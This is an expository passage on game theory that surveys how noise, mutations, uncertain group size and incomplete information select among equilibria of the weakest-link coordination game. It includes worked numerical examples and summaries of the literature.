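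The potential gives the same answer. Frankel and colleagues prove that, under an additional condition that the weakest-link game meets, the choices with the highest potential are selected whatever the shape of the error distribution. The potential of a weakest-link game is a × (lowest effort) − b × (sum of all efforts), because when one player changes effort, this quantity and that player's payoff change by the same amount. When all n players choose effort k, the potential is (a − n·b)·k, which increases with k exactly when b is below a/n.

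The existence of a single limit depends on the conditions in Frankel and colleagues' theorem, especially that one unknown number moves every player's incentives in the same direction. Veiel (2025), in *Essays on Information Economics*, studies two-player games in which each player sees a noisy signal of the whole payoff table. Noise selects a unique equilibrium in almost all such games with two choices each, but Veiel finds that this fails in some games with more choices.

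### Not knowing how many others there are

The cutoff a/n assumes that the players know n. In *Group size as selection device*, De Sinopoli, Ferraris and Meroni (2026) instead make the payoffs common knowledge and the group size uncertain. The number of participants follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for random counts, and each player has a slightly inaccurate estimate of the average number.

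Their example is a new online platform for conversation in a foreign language. Staying out is worth 0.6, and joining is worth 1 if at least one other person joins and 0 otherwise. One person in seven always joins, one in seven never joins, and the rest are undecided. Suppose the average number of people is common knowledge. If it is below about 1.07, the undecided all stay out, and if it is above about 6.41, they all join. In between, both outcomes are equilibria. When each person instead has a slightly noisy estimate of the average, there is only one cutoff, at about 2, and the undecided join if their estimate is above it and stay out if it is below.

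The cutoff rises to about 2.7 if staying out is worth 0.7, and to about 4.4 if a member needs two others instead of one. It falls to about 1.7 if enthusiasts are twice as common. The method requires some enthusiasts, because without them joining would not be dominant at any group size, but their share can be as small as we like.

A large group helps in this example because each member needs only one partner, while in the weakest-link game each extra person might choose low. De Sinopoli and colleagues show that their method also covers games like the weakest-link game, where players take the risk only if the expected group is small enough. They suggest that this may explain why effort declined in the large groups of the 1990 experiments, although their theory is about uncertain group sizes and those groups had a fixed number of members.

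To apply their approach to the running example, we assume that almost nobody is committed to low effort. A player at the cutoff with exactly y others in the group thinks they will all choose high with probability 1/(y + 1). If y follows a Poisson distribution with mean m, the average probability is (1 − e^(−m))/m. With four others on average, this is 24.5%, compared with 20% when there are exactly four. At a cost of 1, high effort survives if the average number of others is below about 3.9, whereas a group of known size must have fewer than three others. Uncertainty about group size therefore makes high effort slightly easier to sustain, because a chance of having very few partners raises the probability of success more than an equal chance of having many lowers it.

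### The objection about distant cases

In the example with errors of up to 0.1, a player who sees an estimate of 1 is certain that the cost is far below 4. At worst, this player can believe that another player's estimate is 1.2, that the other player might think someone else's is 1.4, and so on. It takes about 15 steps to reach a cost of 4, and 150 if the errors are ten times smaller. Yet the prediction of low effort for a group of five depends on what players would do at that cost. Van Damme and Carlsson call this a "remote influence", and Morris and Shin remark that the mere possibility of dominant choices affects behaviour however small the noise is. Van Damme and Carlsson also concede that Rousseau assumed far less reasoning in his hunters, who he thought hardly considered the next day.

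Basteck and colleagues prove that, as the noise vanishes, the selected equilibrium depends only on the payoffs at the true cost and on the shape of the errors. As long as the range of possible costs includes both very high and negative values, it makes no difference how likely these extremes are, how far away they lie or what the payoffs are in between. An analyst therefore can't change the prediction by adjusting the distant cases. For example, a range with many very high costs and few negative ones does not favor low effort.

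They also show that a much simpler game gives the same selection. Suppose each player in the running example sees a noisy estimate of some number. The cost is 1 for any player whose estimate is positive, and low effort is dominant for any player whose estimate is negative. With five players, high effort at a cutoff is worth 4/5 − 1, which is negative, so low effort spreads from the negative estimates to all the positive ones. With three players it is worth 4/3 − 1, which is positive, so low effort does not spread. If high effort is instead dominant for players with negative estimates, it spreads through the group of three but not the group of five. The argument is the same as in the electronic mail game, with estimates in place of messages.

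The proof depends on extreme cases being possible. If everybody knows that effort can never cost more than 3, choosing high at every estimate is an equilibrium for a group of any size, since each player gains at least 1 when all the others do the same. If everybody knows that effort always costs something, choosing low at every estimate is also an equilibrium. The prediction of low effort for five players therefore needs only the possibility that effort is prohibitively costly, while the prediction of high effort for three needs the possibility that people would make the effort for its own sake.

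It also matters which payoff is uncertain. Suppose the cost is known to be 1 and the players have noisy estimates of the benefit a. Low effort is dominant if the benefit is below 1, but high effort is never dominant, because it gains a player nothing when the others choose low. The prediction of low effort then extends to benefits up to n, the number of players. Above n, both equilibria remain. At a = 4, the theory therefore still predicts low effort in a group of five, but it no longer predicts what a group of three will do.

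A further difficulty is that the extreme cases must affect the players together. Van Damme and Carlsson describe two versions of Rousseau's hunt. In one, the hunters estimate how many hares are in the forest. A hunter who sees many hares expects the others to see many too, and the fear that somebody will leave spreads to hunters with lower estimates. In the other, each hunter has a small, independent chance of coming across a hare, so a hunter who meets one learns nothing about what the others have met. Hunting deer is then still an equilibrium for those who have met no hare, provided it is likely enough that none of the others has met one. If each player in the running example has an independent 1% chance of finding effort too costly, all-high remains an equilibrium among the rest in groups of up to 138.

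This second version is a case of Harsanyi's independent shocks, which keep every equilibrium. Van Damme and Carlsson did not think the choice between the two versions could be made on theory alone and said it must depend on the situation. *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games* also asks what makes noisy private estimates a natural or reasonable way to perturb a game. Such estimates suit a group whose members each judge the difficulty of a shared task, but they describe the 1990 experiments less naturally, because the subjects all had the same payoff table and could be unsure only about each other.

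## Noise in what players do, from 1993

In a global game, players misjudge the payoffs slightly but do exactly what they intend. Economists have also studied the reverse, in which players know the payoffs but their actions vary a little at random. Selten's trembles are errors of this kind, and both all-high and all-low survive them. The outcome can differ if the errors are small but always present, or if they keep occurring while a population learns to play.

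### Efforts that miss their targets

In *Noisy Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (Carlsson and Ganslandt, 1997), each player chooses a target effort, and their actual effort is that target plus a small random error. The errors average zero and are independent across players. They could arise because people have not quite settled on how to play, or because they cannot tell exactly how their work will turn into results.

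The model needs a continuous scale, so effort in the running example can now be any number between 0 and 1, with a = 4 and b = 1, though errors can carry it slightly outside this range. If a player raises their target by a small amount d, the extra effort lowers their payoff by b·d. The group minimum rises only if that player's effort turns out to be the lowest. If this has probability p, the player's net gain is (a·p − b)·d on average.

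Ties have probability zero, so exactly one player has the lowest effort, and the players' probabilities of being lowest add up to one. If all players have the same target and error distribution, each probability is 1/n. A player therefore gains by raising their own target if a/n is greater than b, that is, if the cost ratio b/a is below 1/n. With a = 4 and b = 1, a player gains 4/3 − 1 = 0.33 per unit in a group of three and loses 0.20 per unit in a group of five.

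Suppose errors are spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1 and every player aims at 0.50. In a group of three, each player's best reply is to aim at about 0.518. If all three do so, each then wants to aim slightly higher, and this continues until they aim at 1. In a group of five, the best reply to 0.50 is 0.49, so the targets fall step by step to 0. If the errors are a tenth of that size, the steps are ten times shorter but go in the same direction.

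The players can also work this out in advance. In a group of five, aiming above 0.99 is never worthwhile, even if all the others aim at 1. Once everybody knows this, aiming above 0.98 is not worthwhile either, and so on down the scale. In a group of three, the same reasoning works up from the bottom, because nobody should aim below 0.018 even if the others aim at 0. As the errors shrink to zero, only one target remains, which Carlsson and Ganslandt call the noise-proof equilibrium.

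The cutoff a/n is the same as in a global game because both models depend on the 1/n chance that a player has the most extreme error in the group. But here the elimination starts from both ends of the effort scale, so nobody has to consider cases where effort is prohibitively costly or enjoyable for its own sake.

Ganslandt's thesis, *Multi-Market Competition and Coordination in Games* (1997), which includes this joint work, gives a proof that does not need equal error distributions. For any targets, the players' gains from raising their own target by one unit add up to a − n·b, because their chances of being lowest add up to one. If the sum is positive, at least one player wants to aim higher, and if it is negative, at least one wants to aim lower. No player aims above the others by more than the width of the error range, because that player's effort would then never be the lowest.

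If the benefit grows more slowly as effort rises, the noise-proof equilibrium can lie in the middle of the scale. Suppose the benefit is 4 times the square root of the lowest effort and each unit of effort costs 1. Without errors, every common effort from 0 to 4 is an equilibrium, and 4 is the best, with a payoff of 4 for each player. As errors shrink to zero, the group settles at the effort where each player's marginal benefit from raising the minimum equals the number of players. That effort is 1 for two players, 0.44 for three and 0.16 for five, with payoffs of 3, 2.22 and 1.44.

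Ganslandt relates this loss to the economist Bengt Holmström's 1982 analysis of teams that share their output. Holmström showed that if output varies smoothly with each member's effort, the members will not all choose the efficient amount, because each bears the full cost of extra effort while most of the benefit goes to the others. In a weakest-link game without errors, a member who does less lowers everybody's output, including their own, by the full amount, so nobody gains by slacking. With errors, nobody can be sure whose effort will determine the output, and the incentive to let others do the work returns.

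### Why Selten's trembles leave every equilibrium standing

If everybody aims at 0.50 and errors are rare, as in Selten's model, a player can be almost certain that the others will choose exactly 0.50. Choosing more then brings almost no extra benefit, and choosing less loses almost the full benefit a for each unit. Since the cost b lies between these two amounts, neither change raises the player's expected payoff.

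When players make continuous errors, a small increase or decrease in effort from a common target changes the expected benefit at the same rate, a/n per unit. Every player wants to do less if the cost per unit of effort is above a/n, and more if it is below.

Noise leaves a single equilibrium only if the errors are large compared with the gaps between possible targets. Suppose that five players can aim only at 0 or 1 and their errors are at most 0.1. If they all aim at 1, each receives about 2.73, and a player who aims at 0 instead receives about 0. Everyone aiming at 1 is therefore still an equilibrium, and it would remain one with smaller errors. As the errors shrink, an analyst who assumes two effort levels will find both equilibria, while one who assumes a continuous scale will find only one.

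Carlsson and Ganslandt applied their result to a continuous version of the game in the 1990 experiments, where subjects chose whole numbers. The result implies an effort of 1 in the large groups when effort was costly and 7 when it was free, but does not select an equilibrium for the pairs. They also cite Isaac, Schmidtz and Walker's 1989 experiment, in which groups of four chose an effort of either 0 or 62, with a = 1.2 and b = 1. The noise-proof equilibrium is 0, and by round ten 79% of choices were 0.

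Harsanyi and Selten's theory, with payoff dominance left out, also predicts an effort of 1 in the large groups when effort was costly and 7 when it was free, so these data cannot separate the two theories. Carlsson and Ganslandt therefore suggested an experiment at costs where the two theories' predictions differ, as in the running example with five players.

### The potential of the weakest-link game

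Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley pointed out in 1996 that the game in the 1990 experiments has a potential. As in the discussion of global games, it is

P = a·min(e) − b·(e_1 + … + e_n).

With a = 4, b = 1 and two efforts, its values are:

| Number of players choosing high | Potential with three players | Potential with five players |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | −2 | −2 |
| 3 | 1 | −3 |
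| 4 | | −4 |
| 5 | | −1 |

In this table, all-high and all-low each have a higher value than their neighbours, which means that no player gains by deviating alone. All-high has the higher value with three players and all-low has it with five, consistent with the cutoff a/n.

The potential does not measure the group's welfare, because it includes the benefit a only once, whereas the total payoff includes it once for each player. Five players earn 15 in total if they all choose high and nothing if they all choose low.

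Small errors lead the players to maximise the potential, P, even though none of them cares about it. With continuous efforts, P is a surface that rises towards a single highest region but has a sharp ridge wherever the players' efforts are equal. On the ridge, a player who changes effort alone moves downwards, even if a joint change would lead upwards, so the players can get stuck. The errors round off the ridge. On a smooth surface of this shape, a point from which no player can climb alone must be the highest point, so every equilibrium of the game with errors maximises that game's potential.

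### Choosing better options more often

The errors in Carlsson and Ganslandt's model do not depend on the payoffs. In *Minimum-effort coordination games*, Anderson, Goeree and Holt (2001) instead assume that players choose efforts with higher expected payoffs more often, but not always. In a logit equilibrium, the probability of each effort x is proportional to e^(π(x)/μ), where π(x) is its expected payoff given how the others choose, and μ measures the noise. If one effort's expected payoff is μ higher than another's, players choose it about 2.7 times as often.

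If efforts are continuous, Anderson and colleagues find exactly one logit equilibrium for each level of noise. A short calculation shows where it goes as the noise shrinks. A player who considers raising effort slightly from x gains a times the probability that all the others choose more than x, minus b. Averaged over the efforts that players choose, that probability is 1/n, because each of the n players is equally likely to have the lowest effort. The probability density of choices rises where the gain is positive and falls where it is negative. Adding up these changes from one end of the scale to the other gives

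(density at the highest effort) − (density at the lowest effort) = (a/n − b)/μ.

The highest effort is therefore more common than the lowest if b is below a/n, and less common if it is above. For efforts between 0 and 1, with a = 4 and b = 1, the average effort is:

| Noise μ | Three players | Five players |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.13 |

When mistakes are common, group size makes little difference. As they become rarer, the averages approach 1 for three players and 0 for five. Anderson and colleagues liken this limit to risk dominance in two-player, two-choice games. They also show that the logit equilibrium maximises a stochastic potential, which is the average potential plus a term, weighted by μ, that is larger when choices are more spread out. As μ goes to zero, only the ordinary potential remains.

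When effort is costly, this theory also accounts for an effect that Nash equilibrium misses. At any fixed level of noise, effort falls gradually as the cost or the group size rises. According to Crawford, however, the process that produces this result in the theory differs from the one he saw in the experiments, where the random variation died out and groups could settle far from the logit equilibrium.

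With only two effort levels, the logit equilibrium is again not always unique. If μ is 0.1 and a player expects four others to choose high effort, high effort gives a payoff 3 higher than low effort, and the player almost never chooses low. If all five players in a group are choosing high effort, they therefore keep doing so. When efforts are continuous, aiming slightly too low reduces a player's payoff very little, so small shortfalls are frequent and the other players must allow for them.

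Players can reach a logit equilibrium without calculating it. *Noisy Directional Learning and the Logit Equilibrium* (Anderson, Goeree and Holt, 2004) models players who move their decisions towards higher payoffs, with normally distributed errors. This process is stable in every game that has a potential.

### Mutations in a population that learns

In 1993 Kandori, Mailath and Rob, and separately Young, added mistakes to models of how populations learn. Players move towards the best reply to what the population is doing, but with a small constant probability a player "mutates" and chooses something else. Without mutations, the population stays at whichever equilibrium it reaches first. With mutations, it occasionally moves from one equilibrium to another, and in the long run the share of rounds it spends at each does not depend on where it started. An equilibrium is stochastically stable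 if this share does not go to zero as mutations become rarer.

To find the stochastically stable equilibrium, one counts the simultaneous mutations needed to leave each equilibrium. Suppose a group of three is at all-high. If one member switches to low, low becomes the best reply for the other two, whatever effort costs. To leave all-low, two members must switch to high at the same time to make high worthwhile for the third. If the mutation rate is 1%, the chance of leaving is about 3% per round at all-high and 0.03% at all-low. At a rate of 0.1%, the chances are 0.3% and 0.0003%. The group is therefore 100 times as likely to leave all-high as all-low at the higher mutation rate, and 1,000 times as likely at the lower one. This ratio grows without limit as mutations become rarer, so the group spends almost all its time at all-low.

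With n players, one mutation is enough to move the group from all-high to all-low, while the reverse takes n − 1. All-low is therefore the only stochastically stable equilibrium in any group of three or more, even if effort costs 0.01 and brings a benefit of 4. With two players the counts are equal, so both equilibria are stochastically stable. Crawford credits a complete analysis of games like this to Robles. With seven effort levels, the result is again the lowest effort.

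The number of mutations needed to leave an equilibrium changes if players meet in small groups drawn at random from a larger population. Suppose 100 people play in random pairs with a = 4 and b = 1. High effort is the better reply if more than a quarter of the others choose it, so it takes about 25 mutations to leave all-low and about 75 to leave all-high. All-high is therefore stochastically stable, as risk dominance also predicts. If the same people meet in groups of five, high effort is worthwhile only if more than about 71% of the others choose it, so all-low is stochastically stable. In both cases the result matches a rule that Güth and Kalkofen had proposed for other reasons, which selects the equilibrium that withstands the higher rate of mistakes.

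Li, Cong and Wang (2018), in *Stochastic evolutionary dynamics of minimum-effort coordination games*, find the same dividing line for pairs without assuming that anybody chooses a best reply. In their model, people with higher payoffs have slightly more offspring, who usually copy their parent's effort but sometimes mutate, which means they pick an effort at random. When mutations are rare, the most common effort is the highest if the cost ratio is below 1/2 and the lowest if it is above. When mutations are frequent, the most common effort is close to one minus the cost ratio.

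Li and colleagues also divide the population into groups whose members play only with each other. Successful groups attract members, and high effort can then prevail at higher costs. At a cost ratio of 0.75, with about 100 people per generation moving to a random group, high effort prevails if there are more than 100 groups.

Crawford finds that the prediction for a whole population playing one game is consistent with the 1990 data but does not distinguish between three players and fifteen. No finite experiment can refute the prediction, because it describes only the long run. A group of 15 at all-low needs 14 simultaneous mutations to leave, which would happen about once in 10²⁷ rounds at a mutation rate of 1%.

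His main objection is to the constant mutation rate, because people's errors faded in the experiments. For random pairs, Robles showed that if the mutation rate falls towards zero slowly enough, the long-run prediction still holds. If it falls faster, the population stops at an equilibrium that depends on its history.

### When mistakes depend on the situation

The mutation counts also assume that people make mistakes equally often at every equilibrium. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, proved that which equilibrium is selected depends entirely on such restrictions. If the mutation rate can differ between situations, then for any long-run pattern that is possible without mutations, some choice of small rates leads to a pattern close to it. In particular, suitable rates can make any strict equilibrium the long-run outcome.

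Suppose the mutation rate in the group of three is 1% at all-low but one in a million at all-high, perhaps because people who are doing well experiment less. The chance of leaving all-high is then about three in a million per round, and the chance of leaving all-low is still 300 in a million. If the rate at all-high is always the cube of the rate at all-low, the group spends almost all its time at all-high as both rates go to zero.

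Because of this result, analysts have to explain why people make mistakes. Van Damme and Weibull (2002), in *Evolution in Games with Endogenous Mistake Probabilities*, replied with a model in which avoiding mistakes takes effort, called a control cost, and players choose their own error rates. *Evolution with Endogenous Mutations* (2005) explains that these players weigh the payoff they would lose against the control cost, and so make fewer mistakes at the risk-dominant equilibrium. It attributes the result to the players' attention to payoff losses, not to the control costs themselves.

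In the weakest-link game, this kind of attention brings back the cutoff a/n. Suppose that one player at a time reconsiders, and that the probability of a mistake falls exponentially with the payoff it loses. Leaving all-high requires one mistake, which loses a − b, and the others then follow in their own interest. Leaving all-low requires n − 1 mistakes, each of which loses b. With a = 4 and b = 1:

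| Players | Mistakes needed to leave all-high | Mistakes needed to leave all-low | Total loss to leave all-high | Total loss to leave all-low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

If all mistakes are equally likely, all-low is harder to leave with three or more players. If mistakes that lose more are rarer, all-high is harder to leave with two or three players, the two are equally hard to leave with four, and all-low is harder to leave with five. The losses in the table are also the drops in potential on the way from one equilibrium to the other. With three players, the potential falls by 3 from all-high and by 2 from all-low before it rises again.

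Lee, Szeidl and Valentinyi give another reply to Bergin and Lipman in *Contagion and State Dependent Mutations*, which studies games in which people interact only with their neighbours. For any given pattern of mutation rates, there is a population size above which only the risk-dominant equilibrium is stochastically stable. An analyst who knows nothing about the mutation rates can therefore still make a prediction for a large enough population of this kind, but a laboratory group of three or fifteen is not such a population.

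### Small samples and attitudes to risk

Learning can also be noisy because people see only part of what others do. In *Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination* (Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber, 2025), newcomers join a large population, observe a few past rounds and choose the best reply to what they saw. In the weakest-link version, they observe the lowest effort in each round.

All-low is always stable under this process, because a newcomer sees a round without low effort only if everybody in it chose high. Whether all-high is stable depends on how many rounds people observe. At a cost ratio of 1/4, somebody who sees two rounds, one of them with low effort, estimates the chance of success at 50% and chooses high, but somebody who sees only one round, with low effort, chooses low. If a small share of the population chooses low, the chance that a five-player round includes a low choice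 is about five times that share. Low effort therefore spreads from all-high if more than about one newcomer in five relies on a single round.

At a cost ratio of 3/4, a player who observes one bad round out of three chooses low. All-high unravels in a group of any size if everybody observes three rounds or fewer, and it is stable if everybody observes at least five. This agrees with experiments, where higher costs and larger groups reduce effort, although here the noise never vanishes.

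Arigapudi and colleagues also find cases where the population settles on neither equilibrium. If some people rely on a few observations and others on many, a state in which players often fail to coordinate can be stable. In a two-player game where one way of coordinating pays 1.5 times as much as the other, this happens if between 50% and 60% of people observe two others and the rest observe very many. Such a state is never stable if everyone observes the same number of others and that number is more than one.

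*Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang, 2026) keeps the usual mistakes but changes how players value uncertain payoffs. A gamble R is worth (1/β)·log E[e^(βR)], where E denotes the average. As β approaches zero, this approaches the average payoff. A positive β gives more weight to good results, so players are risk-seeking, and a negative β makes them risk-averse.

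Mohammadi and colleagues prove that in large populations that play in pairs, sufficiently risk-seeking players end up at the equilibrium with the higher payoffs, and sufficiently risk-averse players end up at the one with the better worst-case payoff. The result holds for both equally likely mutations and logit choice, though the value of β at which the outcome changes may differ between the two.

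With equally likely mutations, the outcome depends on how players value high effort when their partner is equally likely to choose either action. If a = 4 and b = 1, high effort gives an even chance of gaining 3 or losing 1. Players who care only about the average value this gamble at 1, so all-high is stochastically stable, but a population with a β below about −0.61 values it negatively and ends up at all-low. If b = 3, the gamble is an even chance of gaining 1 or losing 3, and only a population with a β above about 0.61 ends up at all-high. Predicting the outcome therefore requires knowing how players feel about risk as well as the cost ratio.

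### Private differences that leave every equilibrium in place

Carlsson and Ganslandt suggested that the errors in their model might come from slightly imperfect information about how productive people's efforts are. Anderson and colleagues justified theirs partly by uncertainty about payoffs that remains even when experiments state them precisely. Asheim and Yoo (2007), in *Coordinating under incomplete information*, found that small private differences in payoffs do not select an equilibrium in the same way as errors in action, although these explanations might lead one to expect it.

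In Asheim and Yoo's model, players carry out their choices exactly, but each has a private type that measures how much they value the group's output. The types are independent, like the disturbances in Harsanyi's 1973 model. The benefit rises with the lowest effort, at a decreasing rate, and each unit of effort has a constant cost. Asheim and Yoo note that the types could equally represent differences in the cost or productivity of effort.

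In the earlier example, the benefit was 4 times the square root of the lowest effort. Suppose there are two players, and each player's benefit is equally likely to be 5% lower or 5% higher than this. A player with the lower benefit would prefer a common effort of 3.61, and one with the higher benefit would prefer 4.41.

Both players choosing 3.61, whatever their type, is an equilibrium. Each then knows what the other will do, despite not knowing the other's type. Neither player can raise the minimum alone, and doing less is worse for both types. The chance that the other player is also keen is only one half, which is too low to justify a keen player choosing an effort above 3.61.

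By the same reasoning, every common effort from 0 to 3.61 is an equilibrium. If the differences shrink from 5% to 1% and then towards zero, the upper end of this range approaches 4, the best equilibrium of the original game. If players instead make errors in their actions, and those errors shrink towards zero, the only equilibrium left for two players is an effort of 1.

Asheim and Yoo prove the general result for any number of players and for types drawn from a continuous range. One equilibrium is always at least as good as any other for every type of every player, and in the worst equilibrium nobody makes any effort. For a player of a given type, every payoff between these two extremes occurs in some equilibrium. As the differences between types vanish, the range of equilibrium payoffs converges to the range in the original game.

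In the best equilibrium, keener players do not necessarily work harder, because a keen player's extra effort raises the minimum only if everybody else is at least as keen, which is unlikely in a large group. If there are n players and their types are evenly spread, everybody chooses the effort that suits the least keen possible player, unless the keenest possible player values the output more than n times as much. Small differences in taste therefore do not make the players' efforts uncertain.

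The independence of the types is essential because it means that players learn nothing about each other from their own types, like the hunters who come across hares separately. Doubts therefore cannot spread as they do in a global game.

The errors in Carlsson and Ganslandt's model are also independent, yet they select an equilibrium because they occur after players choose. No plan can remove them, so the lowest effort is uncertain whatever the players intend. By contrast, a player knows their type before choosing and can choose the same effort whatever it is.

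Asheim and Yoo therefore advise caution in interpreting the earlier models as models of private information about payoffs. Uncertainty about productivity can still act as an error if players do not know how productive their own effort will be until they have made it. But if each player knows this beforehand and only the other players do not, Asheim and Yoo's result applies.

Random payoffs can lead to logit choices if each possible effort has its own random bonus, because a player may then prefer an effort of 0.37 to one of 0.38 for reasons that have nothing to do with the group. These bonuses scatter players' efforts, but differences in how much players value the output do not.

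Asheim and Yoo conclude that independent private differences cannot by themselves explain the results of the 1990 experiments. Some subjects no doubt cared more about the money than others. In this theory, however, a group of 15 could still have kept choosing 7, as long as every subject cared enough about the money for 7 to be worth choosing when everyone else chose it.

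## Equilibria that survive every unlikely change in payoffs, from 1997

Whether an equilibrium survives small private differences in payoffs depends on how the players' information is linked. An analyst who suspects that the model's payoffs are occasionally wrong seldom knows that link. Kajii and Morris (1997), in *The Robustness of Equilibria to Incomplete Information*, therefore looked for equilibria that survive no matter what the players know about each other, as long as the payoffs are almost always those of the original model.

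### Which games count as close

A nearby game has the same players and choices as the original, but chance picks a state of the world and each player learns something about it. In the working paper behind the article, Kajii and Morris (1995) call the game an ε-elaboration if, with probability 1 − ε, every player has the original payoffs and knows it. In the other states the payoffs can be anything, so a player might enjoy effort, dislike it intensely, or want to do the opposite of everybody else.

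An equilibrium is robust to incomplete information if, for any margin, such as one percentage point, there is a value of ε below which every elaboration has an equilibrium in which the frequency of each combination of choices is within that margin of the original.

The comparison uses average frequencies over all states, and behaviour in a single state can be quite different. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to choose heads half the time, and it is robust. Kajii and Morris describe a nearby game in which neither player ever randomises. Each chooses heads or tails according to what they have learned, and on average each chooses heads half the time.

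Fudenberg and colleagues, and Dekel and Fudenberg, had accepted an outcome if some sequence of nearby games supported it. Kajii and Morris require the outcome to survive in every such sequence, so the analyst cannot justify a prediction by choosing information that favors it.

### How far a rare case can spread

Kajii and Morris's best-known condition for robustness uses p-dominance. An equilibrium is p-dominant if each player's equilibrium choice is a best reply whenever that player thinks it at least p likely that all the others will make their equilibrium choices. With a = 4 and b = 1, high effort is worthwhile if the others are at least 25% likely to all choose high, so all-high is 1/4-dominant for any group size. All-low is 3/4-dominant, because a player who thinks the others will either all choose low or all choose high must be at least 75% sure of low for low to be a best reply.

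An equilibrium is robust if the players' p values add up to less than one. With three players, the sum for all-high is 3/4, so all-high is robust. With five players, the sum is 5/4 for all-high and 15/4 for all-low, so neither meets the condition, which leaves open whether they are robust. All-high would meet it with five players if effort cost less than 0.80, and all-low would if effort cost more than 3.20.

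The proof shows that unusual behaviour can spread only so far from the rare states. Suppose that in 1% of states one of three players finds effort too costly and chooses low. A player with the ordinary payoffs gives up on high effort only if they see less than a 25% chance that both others will choose high. This means that somebody else must already have given up in more than three quarters, by probability, of the states that the player cannot tell apart. So for every 3% of probability in which somebody had already given up, the player adds less than 1% in which nobody had.

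The original 1% can thus lead each of the other two players to give up in less than a further third of 1%, or 0.67% between them. In each of these new states one player has given up, which can in turn influence the other two. They add at most another 0.44%, and so on. The total, 1 + 0.67 + 0.44 + …, is 3%, so the nearby game has an equilibrium in which all three choose high at least 97% of the time. In general, the probability of the equilibrium outcome is at least

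1 − ε·(1 − smallest p)/(1 − sum of the p values).

With five players, each new state can influence four others, so each step can be a third larger than the one before. The sum of the steps then grows without limit, and low effort can spread to every state.

Kajii and Morris construct a game in which this happens. In a version adapted to the running example, chance draws a number k, which is 0 with probability ε, 1 with probability ε(1 − ε), 2 with probability ε(1 − ε)², and so on. Chance also picks one of the five players at random. That player sees k, and the other four see k + 1. A player who sees 0 finds effort too costly, while everybody else has the ordinary payoffs and knows it.

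A player who sees 1 is slightly more than 80% sure that somebody else sees 0 and will choose low. High effort is worth at most 4 × 0.20 − 1 = −0.20 to this player, who therefore also chooses low. A player who sees 2 is more than 80% sure that somebody else sees 1, and the same reasoning applies to every higher number. All five players choose low in every state, however small ε is, so all-high is not robust. With three players, a player who sees 1 is only about 67% sure that somebody else sees 0, so high effort can be worth about 0.33 and this player need not choose low.

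This argument depends on long chains of linked information. In a group of five, low effort takes at least 12 steps to spread to every state from a 1% doubt, and at least 44 from a doubt of one in a million. Kajii and Morris prove that every strict equilibrium survives if the number of states stays below a fixed limit while ε goes to zero, or if the players' information is independent. In reply to the objection about limits, they argue that an analyst who allows only M states should count a doubt as small only if it is around 1/M, and that essentially the same results should then hold.

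### The potential decides for five players

In a group of five, all-low is robust by a result in Takashi Ui's *Robust Equilibria of Potential Games* (1998, published in 2001). Ui proved that, with a restriction on the unusual payoffs, a combination of choices is robust if it has a higher potential than all the others. The failure of all-high is not enough to show that all-low is robust.

In a group of five, the potential is 0 at all-low, −1 at the next best combinations and −4 at the worst. In a nearby game where some players are committed to one choice in the rare states, plans for everybody else that maximize the average potential over all states form an equilibrium. When a player with the ordinary payoffs deviates, their average payoff changes by exactly as much as the average potential, which is already at its maximum, so they cannot gain.

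Suppose every player with the ordinary payoffs chooses low. The potential is then 0 except in the rare states, where it is at worst −4, so its average is at least −4ε. The plans with the highest average potential must do at least as well. Since every combination other than all-low has a potential of −1 or less, players following those plans depart from all-low with probability at most 4ε. If the payoffs are unusual 1% of the time, the nearby game therefore has an equilibrium in which all five choose low at least 96% of the time. For three players, the same calculation gives an equilibrium in which all choose high at least 97% of the time, which matches Kajii and Morris's bound.

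Ui required that a player with unusual payoffs have one choice that is best whatever the others do, which excludes a player who wants to do the opposite of everyone else. Ui left open whether this restriction mattered. According to *Incomplete Information Robustness*, Takahashi showed in 2020 that it can matter.

In the weakest-link game, one player's effort never makes another's less worthwhile. Oyama (2023) explains in *Robustness in Binary-Action Supermodular Games* that the greatest threat to the all-low equilibrium in such games is a player committed to high effort. No other unusual player encourages the rest more, so if all-low survives players committed to high effort, it also survives every other kind of unusual player.

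*Generalized Potentials and Robust Sets of Equilibria* (Morris and Ui 2002, published in 2005) proves the unrestricted result for games in which players' choices reinforce each other, however many choices each player has. The result therefore covers the 1990 experiments, which had seven effort levels. In the large groups, the potential is highest when everybody chooses 1, so that outcome is robust.

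When two players play the game, the seven equilibria in which both choose the same effort have the same potential, and none is robust. If one player is committed to effort 1 in very rare cases, messages like those in the electronic mail game can make the partner just over 50% sure of facing a 1, and the partner's best reply is then also 1. If the player is committed to 7 in those cases instead, the same messages spread effort 7.

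Morris and Ui also show that p-dominance and the potential are special cases of one condition. Their generalised potential is a function that assigns values to sets of choices, such as "heads or tails", instead of single choices. Given a player's beliefs about which sets the others will choose from, the set that makes the function's average highest must contain a best reply, whatever the others choose within their sets. If one combination of sets has the highest value, the equilibria inside it are robust as a group, meaning that every nearby game has an equilibrium close to one of them.

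In one of their examples, two players each choose 0, 1 or 2. If both choose 0 or 1, one gets 3 and the other gets 2, and whether their choices match determines who gets which. If both choose 2, each gets 1. Every other combination gives both players 0. The only equilibrium in which neither player randomises is for both to choose 2, and it is strict. However, the generalised potential is highest on the set containing 0 and 1, so the robust equilibrium is the one in which each player chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability.

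### The exact condition for two choices

These theorems show that certain equilibria are robust, but not that the others aren't. Oyama and Takahashi (2020), in *Generalized Belief Operator and Robustness in Binary-Action Supermodular Games*, found the exact condition for an equilibrium to be robust in almost all games where each player chooses high or low and has more reason to choose high when more of the others do. Oyama and Takahashi (2024), in *Robustness in Binary-Action Supermodular Games Revisited*, extended the result to every such game for the two extreme equilibria, all-high and all-low.

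An extreme outcome is robust if and only if it maximises a monotone potential. For all-low, this is a function of everybody's choices that reaches its highest value only at all-low. When a player switches from low to high, the function must rise by at least the player's gain, or fall by no more than the player's loss. Each player's payoffs can first be multiplied by a positive weight. An exact potential qualifies if it has a unique maximum, but many games without an exact potential have a monotone one.

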